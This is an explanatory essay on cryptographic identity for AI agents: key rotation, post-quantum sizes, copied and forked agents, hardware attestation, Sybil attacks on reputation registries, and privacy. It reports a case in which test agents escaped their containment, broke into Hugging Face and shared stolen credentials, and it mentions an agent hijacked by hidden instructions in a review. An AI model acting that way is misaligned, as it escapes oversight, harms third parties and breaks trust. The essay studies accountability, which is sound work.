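Tor took almost eight years to replace its old keys. *Next-Generation Hidden Services in Tor* (Goulet, Kadianakis and Mathewson, 2013) proposed the design that became version 3, and Tor Browser dropped version 2 addresses in October 2021. The new design was incompatible with older clients, services and directories, and every service that continued had to take a new address and tell its visitors.

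SIDs would cause the same problem. Duda and colleagues want their framework to allow new algorithms without a redesign, and the prefix of an SID leaves room for them. But a new type of key changes both the prefix and the hash, so every agent's identifier would change, although the protocol would still work. With KERI or did:plc, the identifier stays the same because it depends on the first record. A later record can introduce a new type of key if everyone's software accepts it.

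The hash function behind the identifier is harder to replace than the signing key. If somebody found a practical way to create a different first record with the same hash, changing the signing key would not help.

Old signatures become less useful as evidence too. Suppose Lupa has kept a contract that an agent signed with a 1024-bit key. Once attackers can factor keys of that size, the agent's operator can argue that somebody forged the contract. Lupa would need evidence that the signature existed before the attack was practical, such as a dated entry in a log the operator doesn't control.

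### Preparing for quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and ed25519. KERI gives some protection even if one appears without warning. An attacker with such a computer could work out Tern's current private key from its public key, but Tern has published only a hash of its next public key. Tern could reveal that next key in a rotation event, give it no signing power, and name a quantum-resistant key as the new signing key. This works if the event reaches the witnesses before the attacker can break the newly revealed key.

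Trust over IP assumes that a quantum computer has no advantage in reversing a hash. In theory, Grover's algorithm cuts the number of tries to roughly the square root of the usual number. A 256-bit hash would still require about 2^128 steps, so the plan still works.

An SID also contains a hash, but it hides the key only until the agent has to reveal that key so someone can check a signature. The rotation keys in did:plc are exposed from the start because the directory publishes them in its log. They must also be one of two elliptic-curve types, neither of which would withstand a quantum computer.

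Replacing these keys requires room for much larger ones. The table below compares ed25519 with ML-DSA-65, the quantum-resistant scheme that x0x uses. The third row assumes the version 3 .onion format. The last row shows an x0x certificate that links an agent's key to its user's key and contains two public keys, a signature and a date.

| | ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
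| Signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| .onion-style address | 56 characters | 3,128 characters |
| x0x certificate | 136 bytes | 7,221 bytes |

x0x keeps its identifiers short by hashing the keys, but hashing doesn't shorten the signatures. Prakash's token for a chain of five delegations took under 2.5 kilobytes. It needs at least six signatures, which would take nearly 20 kilobytes by themselves with ML-DSA-65.

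did:plc would need new size limits. PLC Directory allows 7,500 bytes for one update. In the encodings that it uses, a single ML-DSA-65 key and one signature would take up about 7,100 of these, with little room for a second rotation key.

Tor can't solve the problem by hashing alone. An ML-DSA-65 key won't fit in a .onion address, because a full domain name is limited to 253 characters. A hash would fit, but a version 3 client needs the complete key to find the service. Goulet and colleagues also require a signature scheme that supports key blinding, which standard ML-DSA does not. A quantum-resistant .onion address would therefore need a different signature scheme or a different way of hiding services from the directories. Agents that don't hide their identifiers from directories can avoid this difficulty.

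Replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing encryption. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, but he can't go back and answer a challenge that Lupa sent in 2026. An operator can therefore start with small ed25519 keys and change them later, as long as its identifiers can remain valid after the change.

x0x has chosen quantum-resistant keys from the start, but its agent identifiers are still hashes of those keys. If an x0x agent's key leaks, the replacement gets a new identifier. The user can sign certificates for both the old and the new agent, which would show Lupa that they belong to the same user. They wouldn't show that the new agent has the old one's memory, or that it runs the same software.

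## What a key proves about the agent that holds it

A valid signature shows that some person or program with access to the private key signed the message. When Lupa Hotels waives the deposit, it also assumes that the agent asking for a room is the one that behaved well eleven times before. That assumption may be false if somebody has copied the agent, changed its software or taken over its key.

### Two copies with one key

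An agent is largely a collection of files. An ed25519 key pair takes up 64 bytes, the memory is usually text or a database, and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a much larger file. Anyone who can read all three can start a second agent with the same knowledge and identifier. If the agent calls a model on an AI lab's servers, copying the memory, the key and a little surrounding software is enough, because both agents can call the same model.

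Suppose Tern runs Maria's instance in a data centre in Frankfurt, copies it to Dublin and forgets to stop the original. Both instances then contact Lupa and answer its challenges correctly, so Lupa sees one SID, valid signatures and two network addresses. It would see the same from an honest agent that had just moved.

The copies soon diverge. The one in Frankfurt learns that Maria has cancelled her trip, while the one in Dublin reads a review with hidden instructions and starts making bogus bookings. Chan and colleagues would treat them as separate instances, because what happens to one no longer affects the other. But Lupa records the bogus bookings under the SID that both copies share. A challenge would expose an impostor who had copied only the ID, but the Dublin copy would pass because it has the key.

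Numbering the messages would help. Suppose the instance puts a counter and a hash of its previous message into everything it signs, and had reached message 11 when Tern copied it:

```
Frankfurt:  12, hash(message 11), "cancel the room in May"
Dublin:     12, hash(message 11), "book 40 rooms in June"
```

If Lupa receives both, it has two different signed messages with the same number, which it can show to anyone. Dublin could skip to 13 to avoid the clash, but the hash in its message would still point to message 11 instead of Frankfurt's message 12. An honest agent can also repeat a number if its operator restores it from an old backup after a crash, so the clash proves that the history split but doesn't prove that anyone cheated. It also doesn't show which copy is the original, since both have a genuine history up to message 11.

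Lupa won't notice the fork if the Frankfurt copy writes to Lupa and the Dublin copy writes to an airline. Gaps in the message numbers don't reveal the fork, because any agent that deals with several companies leaves gaps in what each one receives. To catch the fork, the companies would need a shared log that accepts a message only if it follows the latest entry, and they would have to ignore messages that aren't in the log.

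Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tested such a rule on Solana, a public blockchain, by submitting two updates that both continued from an agent's third recorded step. The blockchain accepted one as step four and rejected the other because step three was no longer the latest.

A shared log has its own problems. Suzuki notes that the same key can have a separate history on another blockchain, so companies would have to agree on which log counts. The two copies could also cooperate by each fetching the latest entry before signing. The log would then show one unbroken history, even though two agents with different memories were taking turns to write it. The log would also delay honest agents, since every message would have to wait for an entry, and it would let the public see how often each agent acts.

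### The Hansa market

An identifier can also pass to a new controller without any visible change. Hansa was a market for drugs and other illegal goods with a .onion address. After German police arrested its two administrators, the Dutch National Police took control of the site on 20 June 2017 and secretly ran it until they shut it down on 20 July. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that day that investigators had seized servers in the Netherlands, Germany and Lithuania. The Dutch police had also collected buyers' delivery addresses and passed about 10,000 foreign ones to Europol.

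Buyers and sellers kept connecting to the site throughout the month, so the police must have had the private key. The Tor client's checks could not detect that someone else now held it.

Lupa could face the same situation without police involvement. Tern might sell its business to a less careful company, or an employee with access to the servers might start using Maria's instance for himself. Lupa's challenge would still get a correct answer in either case.

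### Which changes make a new agent?

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest rules for when a deployer should issue a new ID. The table compares these rules with what happens to an identifier computed from a key if nobody intervenes.

| Change | Suggested rule | Key-based identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reloaded: the deployer saves an instance and restarts it later | Keep the ID | Stays the same if the deployer saved the key |
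| Branched: two versions continue from a shared history | Give each branch its own ID, with a link to the ancestor's | Both branches have the same one |
| Composite: somebody combines several instances into a new one | Issue a new ID, with links to the parts | Depends on which key the new instance gets |
| Fine-tuned: further training changes the model | Change the part of the ID that names the system, with a link to the old one | Stays the same |

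A reloaded instance keeps its ID because its past incidents still help predict what it will do. Branches need separate IDs because they can behave independently. Under this rule, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a branch. A composite gets a new ID because its parts may keep running alongside it.

Chan and colleagues point out that if every ID links to its ancestors, it makes little difference exactly where one instance ends and the next begins, because a reader can find the same history either way. An agent with a key could link itself to a copy by signing a statement that names the copy's new key.

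But users can easily avoid the links. A user can paste an old conversation into a new instance by hand, and the deployer would notice only by comparing its users' conversations, which is intrusive. A user can also combine two hosted instances with software on a laptop, and neither deployer would see the composite. People will want to keep the links when their agents have good records and drop them when the records are bad.

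Two agents that act independently should at least not share an identifier, so a copy should get its own key before it does anything. Changes to the model are harder to judge. Fine-tuning might only make an agent more polite, or it might remove its safeguards. If every update ended the identifier, Tern's agents would lose their records each time the laboratory released a new model, and an operator could escape a bad record with a trivial update. It seems better to keep the identifier and attach a dated notice of the change. Lupa could then ask for deposits again until the updated agent had proved reliable.

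The rules don't cover a change of controller. Operators could publish a notice of that too, but the Dutch police had good reason not to, and a thief would too. Any notice is only as reliable as the person who writes it, so several designs bind the key to something that others can check, such as a machine, a program or the weights of a neural network.

### Keys that stay inside a chip

Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or protected firmware that makes signatures without releasing the private key. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a worldwide registry of agents that uses TPMs and similar hardware. His text is an Internet-Draft, like the one that defines SIDs. In the May version, Drake describes enrolment with a TPM roughly as follows:

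1. The agent's machine contacts a registrar, a company that handles enrolment. It sends the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's built-in key, along with the public half of a new signing key that the chip has generated.
2. The registrar checks the certificate against a list of approved manufacturers.
3. The registrar hashes the built-in public key and asks the registry whether that chip already belongs to another agent.
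4. The registrar encrypts a secret in such a way that only a chip holding both keys can recover it.
5. The machine returns the secret, and the registrar records the signing key under a new identifier.

The October version uses identifiers such as `id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg`. The registry draws the 20 letters after `id-` at random, leaving out vowels so that nobody will hoard identifiers that spell words. These identifiers aren't self-certifying, because the link to the key exists only in the registry's records. That also lets an agent change its hardware and keep its identifier. In the May version, it does this by signing with a device it has already enrolled. The registry never deletes or reassigns an identifier, even after the agent retires.

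With this scheme, Tern could copy the memory and the software, but the signing key would stay in the Frankfurt chip, so the copy in Dublin could not sign by itself. A correct answer to Lupa's challenge would show that an enrolled chip had signed it, which is stronger evidence than a signature from a key in a file.

Tern could still run both copies by adding the Dublin chip to the same identifier, because Drake lets an agent enrol several devices for backup, migration or extra capacity. An agent can give up this option by locking itself permanently to one chip, but it then loses its identity if the chip fails. Even the lock wouldn't stop the Dublin copy from sending its messages to Frankfurt for signing, because the chip there signs whatever the software on its machine submits. Malware on that machine could use the key in the same way. Drake concedes this in the May version, which promises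 "identity, not host integrity". Tern could also replace its model or erase its memory without affecting the key.

Each accepted chip can back only one identity, but one server may run hundreds of Tern's instances. To give each instance its own identifier at the two highest levels of assurance, Tern would need a separate TPM or physical security token for every customer's agent. A cloud company can supply virtual TPMs instead, but Lupa would then depend on that company to keep the keys apart. Lupa also has to trust that the registrar carried out the enrolment checks. The lowest level still allows software keys, which have no hardware protection against copying.

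A TPM can provide evidence about software as well. While the machine starts up, it hashes each program before running it, and the chip adds the result to a running total:

```
new total = hash(old total | hash of the next program)
```

The chip can sign this total together with a fresh challenge, which is a form of attestation. Lupa would compare the total with the value for software it accepts, and any altered program would produce a different total. Drake leaves these checks to other systems that deployers can use alongside the registry. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) is more ambitious and aims to let an agent prove that it runs an authorised model and policy without exposing sensitive data.

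Every software update changes the total, so someone has to keep the list of accepted totals up to date. A total covers only what the machine measured when it loaded the software. A hotel review with hidden instructions can change what the agent does without changing the total, because it doesn't alter any program.

### Identifiers built from a program's code

A thief with an agent's key can run a malicious program and sign its output as the agent's. Lin, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) by making the program part of the identifier. Their system, BAID, builds an agent's identifier from separate hashes of its code and configuration, an identifier for its user and a readable name. A blockchain contract stores the record.

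Publishing a hash doesn't prove that the agent is running the program with that hash. BAID therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let others check the result of a computation without seeing its private inputs. The agent's program runs inside a virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program with the registered hash turned particular inputs into a particular output. Checking the proof takes milliseconds and doesn't require the code.

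The agent produces three kinds of proof:

- The user matches a stored face template.
- The configuration on the machine matches the hash on the blockchain.
- The program processed each turn of the conversation correctly.

For the face check, a neural network turns a camera image into 128 numbers, and the program measures how closely they point in the same direction as the stored ones. With only two numbers per face, a stored template of (3, 4) and a new image of (4, 3) would give:

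```
similarity = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
```

Each proof after the first includes a check of the proof before it, so the last one covers the whole conversation in order. If somebody removes or rearranges a turn, the chain no longer verifies.

BAID verifies an agent's program as well as its key, so a thief who ran different code would fail even with the right key. But many agents leave most of their decisions to a model on somebody else's servers, and the program's hash doesn't cover that model. BAID checks the model's replies with zkTLS, which proves that data came from a particular web server over an encrypted connection. For Tern's agent, this would show that a reply came from the laboratory's server, but not which model produced it. The laboratory could replace the model without changing the agent's identifier.

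The face check may also be weaker than it looks, because the formula requires only that two lists of numbers be similar enough. Someone who controlled the machine and had the stored template could submit the template as the new image and get a perfect similarity of 1. To prevent that, the system would need separate evidence that the image came from a camera.

BAID doesn't stop Tern from running the same program in Frankfurt and Dublin. Both copies could extend the chain of proofs from the point where they split, because the blockchain record contains the program's hash but not the agent's latest state. Tern could also register a harmful program, and BAID would prove that the agent was running it.

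Ethereum measures the work of a transaction in units called gas. In tests by Lin and colleagues, registering a user took 390,325 gas and registering an agent took 507,763, about 24 times the 21,000 for a simple payment. Updating an agent's record took another 128,837, and even a small bug fix changes the program's hash. These costs might be acceptable for an agent that runs for years, but not for a sub-agent that runs for five minutes.

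### Weights computed from a private key

With BAID, an operator can give the same program a new key. Suzuki's August 2026 system ties the two together by computing the agent's neural network from its private key. The network is tiny. It has 5 inputs, 16 internal values that it carries from one step to the next, and 5 outputs, which makes 416 weights:

```
5 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 5 = 80 + 256 + 80 = 416
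```

The program sets the weights by feeding the private key into HKDF, a standard function that stretches a short secret into a longer string of random-looking bytes. The program takes 1,664 bytes of the output, four for each weight, and converts each group of four into a number between -0.25 and 0.25. The same key always gives the same weights. Nobody trains the network, and in the basic design the weights never change.

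The agent registers on Solana's public test network with its public key, a hash of its weights and a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the same private key. It keeps the private key and the weights secret. For every step after that, it submits a signature and a new proof, and a program on the blockchain checks that:

- the hash of the weights used in this step matches the registered one
- the step started from the internal state that the previous step ended with
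- the network computed its new state correctly
- the agent's private key signed the update

The signature is enough to keep out anyone who doesn't have the key. The check on the weights guards against the operator, who has the key and could otherwise swap the network unnoticed. In Suzuki's substitution test, a modified program used different weights for one step, which produced a different hash, so the blockchain rejected the update.

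In the main run, the agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes, and the blockchain rejected none of them. Suzuki's software restarted twice and resumed from the recorded state each time. In a separate 20-step test, two agents with different keys received the same inputs and their internal states diverged, while a pair with the same key stayed identical. Suzuki also simulated 500 pairs with different keys, and all of them diverged by more than the minimum he had set in advance.

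These results show that the mechanism works at this scale, although Suzuki, like Prakash, chose the attacks himself. The identical pair also shows the limit of the design. Anyone who copies the private key can recompute the entire network, and their copy will behave exactly like the original when given the same inputs.

The operator keeps considerable power over the agent. He can stop it by no longer submitting proofs, and in the basic system he also chooses its inputs. Before registration, he can generate many keys and keep one whose random weights behave as he wants. A leaked key is a worse problem than under KERI, because a new key would produce a different network. Suzuki's only remedy is to abandon the agent and register a new one.

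Each proof took an average of 39 seconds on a graphics card. Suzuki acknowledges that such a small network could be checked with fewer resources if the operator published the 416 weights with a single proof that they came from the key. Anyone could then rerun each step. Proofs make more sense for larger networks, because the blockchain's work stays the same as the network grows. The time to generate a proof does grow, and Suzuki expects it to rise roughly in line with the amount of computation once that outweighs the fixed overhead.

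### Why this doesn't work for a trained model

The language model behind Maria's instance is useful because training on an enormous amount of text adjusted its weights. HKDF produces weights that look random, and a network with random weights can't book a flight. Training the network afterwards would change the weights, so they would no longer match the key.

Searching for a key that happens to produce a trained model is hopeless. Take a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each:

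```
possible private keys       = 2^256
possible settings of weights = 2^(7 billion × 16) = 2^(112 billion)
```

The keys can reach only one in every 2^(112 billion - 256) settings. Many settings would work about equally well, but they are still a tiny fraction of the total, and the only way to search for a key that reaches one would be to try keys at random.

Another obstacle is that computing each instance's weights from its own key would prevent instances from sharing a model. A laboratory can serve millions of instances from the same weights. With separate weights, a million instances would need 14 gigabytes each, or 14 petabytes in total, and the laboratory could no longer handle their requests in shared batches.

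Part of Suzuki's design could still be useful. His check at each step only compares the weights with a registered hash, so it would also work with trained weights. A laboratory could publish a model's hash and prove that it had used that model for a given reply. This would fill the gap that zkTLS leaves in BAID, although each proof would take far more work because the 7-billion-weight model has about 17 million times as many weights as Suzuki's network. The proof also wouldn't distinguish Maria's instance from any other, because they would all have the same hash.

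Memory distinguishes one instance of a shared model from another. Suzuki suggests that a language agent's identity could consist of a signed series of commitments to its prompts and memories, which could continue even if the underlying model changed at every step. He leaves the design to a later report. Such a series would fit the idea of an agent instance better than weights do, but it would not prevent copying. If Tern copied Maria's instance to Dublin on Monday night, both copies would have the same signed memories up to that point, and detecting the duplication would again require a shared log.

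## Tracking agents that can change or withhold their keys

A copied or altered agent can keep its SID, so a record under that SID may describe a different agent from the one now using it. Services could still find such records useful, much as lenders use credit histories that contain mistakes.

To build a record, Lupa Hotels would have Maria's instance sign every request, along with the date and Lupa's identifier. Lupa stores the signed request and adds the outcome, such as whether the guest arrived and paid. If the instance books 40 rooms and nobody turns up, Lupa signs a report and sends it, with the original request, to a database that other hotels use. A hotel that later receives a request from the same SID looks up the SID and decides whether to accept the booking, refuse it or ask for payment in advance.

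The instance's signature proves to the other hotels that somebody with its key asked for the 40 rooms, but they have to rely on Lupa's claim that the guests never arrived. Lupa may be mistaken or may want to harm a competitor's agent.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, makes such records public. Its Identity Registry numbers agents in order of registration and links each number to a wallet, whose private key controls the number. Its Reputation Registry accepts scores for an agent from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The numbers aren't self-certifying, but anyone with a key pair can get one by paying a transaction fee.

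A bad record deters misconduct only if an agent can't easily escape it. An agent can escape its record by generating a new key or by not signing its requests.

### One computer, many keys

The desktop computer that could test 10 million keys a second for look-alikes could just as easily use each key as a new agent's identity. This makes whitewashing easy, because an agent with a bad record can drop its SID and return under another. It also allows Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many different ones, such as to write a hundred good reviews of its own agent.

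Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer can tell, without help from an authority, that two identities belong to different parties. His example identity was a hash of a public key, which is essentially what an SID is. Nobody can forge such an identity, but one party can have any number of them. The only direct way for two strangers to show that they are separate parties is to do something that one of them couldn't do alone.

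Lupa could try this with a puzzle. It sends each caller a random number y and a time limit, and asks for values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in 20 zero bits. Finding them takes about a million tries, and checking them takes one. A computer that can solve only one puzzle in the time allowed can't pass as two callers. Douceur proved that tests like this have four limits:

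- The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest caller. If that is a phone, a server with the power of 1,000 phones can pose as 1,000 callers.
- Lupa must test everyone at the same moment. If a puzzle takes ten seconds and callers can arrive at any time, one machine can earn 8,640 identities a day.
- Vouching doesn't help against a large enough attacker. If Lupa accepts anyone whom five accepted callers vouch for, an attacker with five identities can vouch for as many more as he likes.
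- Services that vouch for callers must also test them at the same moment. If 100 hotels run their tests at different times and five vouchers are enough, even a weak machine can show a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20.

Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large system could meet. Agents seem an especially bad case, since their computing resources range from laptops to data centres. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that an authority has to make sure each party gets only one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks.

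Lupa can still rely on eleven good stays under one SID, but it can't assume that eleven SIDs belong to eleven different agents.

### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

Whitewashing also harms honest agents, because services can't tell them from cheats who have changed keys. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how large this harm must be.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Each player can see everything that happened under the other's current identifier. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them.

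If nobody can change identifiers, the rule "cheat only those who broke this rule in the previous round" keeps everyone honest. But if new identifiers are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra point, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. To prevent this, newcomers must do enough worse than players with good records that a player loses at least as much by starting again as it gains by cheating.

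In the scheme Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A cheated newcomer gets -1 point instead of 1, a loss of 2. If few players leave each round, cheating newcomers about half the time is enough to cancel the 1 point that a whitewasher gains. If 10% leave each round, the figure rises to about 58%, partly because some cheats leave before they take that loss.

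With α for the share of players who leave each round, the average score per round comes to:

```
average score = 1 - α/(2 - α)

α = 0.10  (players last 10 rounds on average):  0.95
α = 0.25  (players last 4 rounds on average):   0.86
```

Without the need for dues, the score would be 1. The main theorem is that no other arrangement scores noticeably higher in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is for everyone to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheats. In theory this deters all cheating without requiring dues from newcomers, but a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

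Lupa's deposit is a mild form of dues. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, a trader without a record had to send his card first. The formula suggests that dues will burden agents more than people, because many agents are short-lived. A sub-agent that runs for five minutes might make one purchase and remain a newcomer the whole time.

### Charging for a fresh start

An entry fee could replace dues. If a new identifier cost more than an agent could gain by cheating, services could trust newcomers at once. However, a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. Suppose players last ten rounds and expect to earn about 10 points in total, and a rich player minds paying a given sum one-hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 point a rich player gains by cheating, and a poor player would not pay that much to earn 10.

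A deposit is easier on honest agents because they get it back, but someone has to decide who forfeits it. Lupa can decide this for its own rooms, and a guest who disagrees can book elsewhere next time. A single deposit covering an agent's conduct everywhere would need an arbiter with the power to confiscate it.

Another option is to tie identifiers to scarce hardware. Under Drake's rule of one identity per chip, a thousand identifiers would take a thousand security tokens, which would cost $30,000 at $30 each. That would deter a spammer, but not a thief who needs only one new identifier to divert a $50,000 payment. A cheat can also return for free at the registry's lowest level of trust, which accepts software keys, so services have to treat that level with more suspicion. This approach also relies on an authority to vouch for the chips, as Douceur pointed out about an earlier hardware scheme.

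Capping registrations does little unless the registry can identify applicants. Suppose it accepts 1,000 registrations a day, and an attacker submits 99 of every 100 applications. The attacker gets about 990 of the places while honest agents wait. A limit of one per wallet is no better, because anyone can create wallets for free, just as they can keys. A limit of one per person would work, but it needs an authority that can tell people apart.

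*AgentValve* (2026) keeps identifiers free to create but limits what an attacker can gain from having many. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and these amounts limit payments. If honest agents extend a total of $50 to a thief's group of identities, adding a thousand more identities doesn't raise that limit. But an honest newcomer whom nobody knows gets no trust, so this approach also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

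### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within days. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on all three blockchains up to 13 May and found 173,473 registered agents, most of them empty entries or near-copies.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
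|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

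The first 10,000 agent registrations on Ethereum took under eight hours. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, traced them to 394 wallets, ten of which held just over half. One transaction registered 182 agents at once. Only 72 of the 10,000 had a description that Liu's software could retrieve and read.

Duplicates are common even among agents that have descriptions. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different texts among 98,702 usable descriptions. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates account for 85% of the agents with usable descriptions. Yet ownership there looks widely spread, with the top 1% of wallets holding only 12% of agents. This could mean that thousands of people use the same product, or that a few people use thousands of wallets. The registry provides no way to tell which, as Douceur's argument predicts.

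Empty entries, or many entries held by a few accounts, aren't proof of an attack. People may reserve a number before their agent is ready, and platforms register agents on behalf of customers. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and transferred nearly all of them to different wallets. But the total number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents exist.

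The ratings are worse. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average of scores, which can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about -155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if scores had to lie between 0 and 100, one more rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90. Adding that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. Agents there whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, 259 times as much.

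The standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and leaves the filtering to reputation services that its designers expect to emerge. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by checking which wallet first sent each reviewer money, and flagged groups that shared a source. A shared source doesn't prove a single owner, because unrelated customers of one company might also share one. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

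They recommend replacing the average with a median or a similar measure that extreme scores can't shift. This would stop the -155,000 attack, but an agent on Base has only about four ratings on average, so five false ones, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would control its median. They also recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task, which at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain don't do. That would help against strangers who have never used an agent, but an owner could still pay his own agent from a second wallet and praise it, losing only the fees.

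### How investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in

An agent can also escape a record by not signing. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dates their entry to 9 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in a week later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although it had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that the activity came from many short-lived sandboxes, isolated environments for running programs.

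The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. A technical report from OpenAI gives most of the dates on which the two companies worked this out:

- 17 July: OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data.
- 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.
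- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The companies traced the agents by comparing evidence each had collected separately, without using any agent identifier. This depended on OpenAI noticing the activity, investigating it and getting in touch.

If every request had contained an SID that OpenAI had published as its own, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion. But agents that use stolen credentials have no reason to add a signature that reveals where they come from. Hugging Face couldn't have treated a missing signature as a warning either, since most legitimate visitors don't sign their requests.

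OpenAI could have had a gateway sign everything its agents sent out, instead of leaving signing to them. But a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, and these agents had escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them. Separate keys might have saved some time working out which agent did what, but only for actions they signed. The agents passed stolen credentials to one another, and might have done the same with signing keys.

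Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware, and didn't need to know who the attacker was to do so. Once the operator was known, OpenAI could shut the agents down at the source, and Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite the case to argue for agent IDs. They warn that investigators may not be able to trace the next attack if a malicious operator covers his tracks, or if an AI with no human principal runs on poorly monitored machines. Those agents are also the least likely to sign anything, but IDs could still hinder them when they need a service that requires one. Hadfield and colleagues suggest requiring IDs for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. Such a rule wouldn't have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but it might limit what a runaway agent could do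 next.

### Giving agents a reason to sign

An agent with a bad record can use its old SID, a new one or none at all, and its operator will choose whichever gets the best treatment. Suppose Lupa sets these terms:

| Request | What Lupa allows |
|---|---|
| No signature | Viewing prices, up to ten searches a minute |
| New SID | Booking one room with a full deposit |
| SID with eleven good stays | Booking several rooms with no deposit |
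| SID with confirmed bad reports | Nothing |

The ban in the last row does little by itself, because a banned agent can return with a new SID. But the agent does lose the better treatment it had earned with eleven good stays. If Lupa also let unsigned callers book several rooms without a deposit, the agent would lose nothing and would have no reason to sign.

Limits on unsigned requests can also affect people. If Lupa refuses an agent that works through Maria's browser session, it may also refuse Maria. It could ask everyone to prove that they are human, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that such checks burden people. They propose letting each service decide whether to ignore identity, confirm that an ID exists or ask for details. Leaving the choice to each service makes sense for a weather forecast. For anything an attacker wants, the services that ignore identity will attract the agents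 that the others turn away.

### What a shared identifier reveals about people

If every service did insist on signatures, the record would follow Maria as well as her agent. Suppose her instance uses the same SID everywhere:

```
airline:     SID A   flight to Rome on 7 May, medical assistance
recruiter:   SID A   job interview in Rome on 8 May
hotel:       SID A   one night in Rome, under €90
```

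The airline knows Maria's name from her passport. If the three companies pool their logs or sell them to the same data broker, all of them can learn that Maria has a medical condition, a tight budget and plans to leave her job. The SID links their records, so none of them has to break any encryption.

Flanagan gives a similar example of someone who needs a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to an interview without her employer finding out. Websites already track people, but Flanagan argues that agents can reveal more, because their requests may include what the user is trying to achieve and the limits the user has set. A record of visits to airline websites wouldn't show any of that. She thinks a program can be identified as an agent without identifying its user, but the information that services exchange in order to trust the agent might still reveal who the user is.

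IETF 127 included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a new working group. Traceability here means following an action back through a chain of agents to whoever authorised it. Flanagan doesn't oppose this, and considers liability perhaps the best reason for identifying agents, but she worries about who else could reconstruct that chain. She notes that a service can check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

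Public registries make the problem worse. Under ERC-8004, a reviewer can mark a rating as revoked but can't delete it. If Maria's agent rated a clinic's agent, anyone who later connected her agent's wallet to her could find the rating.

### A separate key for each service

Maria's instance can avoid this by using a different key for each service. It doesn't have to store them all, because it can compute each one from a single master secret with HKDF, the function that Suzuki used to generate weights:

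```
private key for Lupa         = HKDF(master secret, "lupahotels.example")
private key for the airline  = HKDF(master secret, "airline.example")
```

Lupa sees the same SID at every visit and can keep its record of eleven stays. The airline sees a different SID, and nobody without the master secret can link the two from the SIDs alone.

In exchange, Maria loses the shared record. The airline can't link her to her eleven good stays, so she has to earn trust again at each new service. The system also makes cheating easier. An agent that defrauds one hotel can move on to the next with a clean record, and its new SID won't look suspicious, because honest agents also use a new one at each hotel.

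Maria could bring her record to the airline by signing one statement with both keys, which would prove that the two SIDs have the same owner. A cheat could do the same, but would mention only the hotels where he had behaved well.

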